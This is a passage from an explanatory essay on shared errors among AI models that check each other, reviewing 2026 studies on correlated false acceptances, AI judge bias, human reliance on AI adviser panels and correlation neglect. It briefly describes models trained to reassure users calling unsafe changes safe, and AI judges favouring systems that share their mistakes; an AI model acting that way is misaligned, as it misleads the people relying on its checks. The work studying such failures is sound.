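Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what happens when one model checks another and both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. Their correlation is also between records of right and wrong verdicts, but it covers only the false claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

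p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues made part of this comparison with simple classifiers that extract a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

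The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The two models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (4% + 5.8%). Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5% and most of the benefit is lost.

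Other studies also found that using models from different developers helps, but by varying amounts. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Chen found that a varied panel did better than repeated answers from one model when the quality of the answers was similar. The manager should therefore prefer a second developer's model if it is about as accurate as the first one's, but she should not treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

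She can also catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their direct answers. It cannot expose errors when the models consistently give the same wrong answer.

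### Shared error and shared bias

Three systems might all call a software change safe because of a shared error, such as misreading the same unusual line of code. On another question, the same weakness might make them too cautious. If they call the change safe because training has rewarded all of them for reassuring users, they have a shared bias, which pushes their answers the same way on many questions. This resembles the Ankara experiment, in which both senders gained from the same wrong choice and receivers trusted their agreement more than those incentives justified.

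Correlations do not distinguish between the two problems, and they can miss a constant bias. Suppose three advisers each overstate a number by 10, plus or minus an unrelated random error. The random errors are uncorrelated, so the formula counts the advisers as three independent votes, but the average of their estimates is still about 10 too high.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging may not remove a shared error. The models made rough estimates of unknown quantities and tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging repeated answers from one model removed the random part of its error, because those answers varied independently. But on three of the four question sets, averaging across 14 or 15 different models hardly reduced the error that remained. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging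 would have cut the remaining error to about a quarter.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. Several similar judges could therefore all favour a system because it makes the same mistakes they do.

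Changing developers helps most against a bias that comes from one company's interests, such as a drug maker's wish to sell its own drug. It helps much less if every company trains its models to please users. An adviser with a reason to argue the other way, like the critic in a debate, counters a shared bias more directly. But if the critic misreads the same line of code as the other advisers, it will miss the error too, and the manager would learn more from running the software on a test machine.

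### What people do with several AI opinions

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use panels of one, three or five AI advisers. In their main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read each adviser's prediction and explanation, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

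Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference.

Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, though with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The advisers had learned from the same data, so their errors probably overlapped.

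The level of agreement among advisers affected people much more than the number of advisers. For panels of five, the table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority changed their answer to match it.

| How the five advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

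Accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. A nearly even split also contains little information, so people may have had little to gain from it.

Unanimous panels were persuasive even when they were wrong. In the groups with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it in 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task, when all three advisers opposed them. When one adviser dissented from the wrong majority, they kept it in 60% to 75%. But people also accepted a correct majority view less often when the panel was divided (31% to 46% of cases) than when it was unanimous (54% to 90%). Dissent made people rely on the panel less, but did not clearly help them tell when it was right.

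People reported little pressure to conform. Their average rating on a scale from 0 to 6 was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group and did not change significantly with the number of advisers. People who felt more pressure changed their answers more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be chance. Another 88 people received advice from three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy or reliance on the advice. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. Most seem to have treated agreement among the advisers as evidence, which was often sensible because unanimous panels were usually right.

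In these comparisons, the cases that divided the advisers may also have been harder for people. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by showing or hiding agreement on the same cases. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial assessments agreed, so agreement did not predict accuracy.

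People still treated agreement among the partial assessments as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, people who saw them followed 80% of correct verdicts, compared with 71% without them, but rejected only 25% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, and people rejected about 46% of wrong verdicts either way. The figures for wrong verdicts come from only eight cars of each kind. Even so, the result counts against the idea that simply displaying dissent makes people more careful. Participants received no explanation of what the disagreement meant, and they still had a single overall verdict to follow.

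Both partial assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for such overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent confirmation, and cites earlier experiments in which people did this.

The same mistake can arise with a single AI adviser. Suppose a test report justifies odds of 3 to 1 that the manager's software is safe, and both she and her AI system have read it. If she counts the system's verdict as separate evidence of equal strength, her odds rise to 9 to 1 and her confidence from 75% to 90%, although she has learned nothing new. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that someone who double counts this way can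 become less accurate when the AI gets better. Trusting the AI too little can partly offset the double counting.

### Forming judgements separately

People can avoid being swayed by AI advice if they answer before they see it and a fixed rule then combines their answers with the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

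Berger and colleagues applied the rule to 10 existing datasets, on topics from skin cancer to faked videos, by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI help. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's answer as advice. The rule was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall.

Most of the gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently reached the AI's answer 71% of the time. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong. People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time after receiving wrong advice, but the second person overruled the AI only 47% of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time across the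 datasets.

The rule needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the people who received advice had no such help, so some of the improvement may come from the additional judge and not from independence. The method also used one AI at a time, so it does not show how well several would work together. But adding a person to a panel may bring more variety than adding another model. Kohli estimates that ten people would supply four to six effective votes on questions where nine models supplied a little over two.

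Getting separate answers from AI systems before they see each other's work stops one from copying another's mistake. It cannot remove mistakes they learned from similar training data, or a bias they all had from the start. It does let the manager see disagreement that a discussion might hide. In the debate experiment with human judges, counting the judges' separate votes also seemed to help, while group discussion did not.

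Berger and colleagues' rule also needs people who can judge the case themselves. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews without help were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. The rule did worse on that dataset than three of the versions in which people received AI advice with additional information. The manager who cannot read the code would face the same problem, and a colleague with no more expertise would not help much as a tiebreaker.
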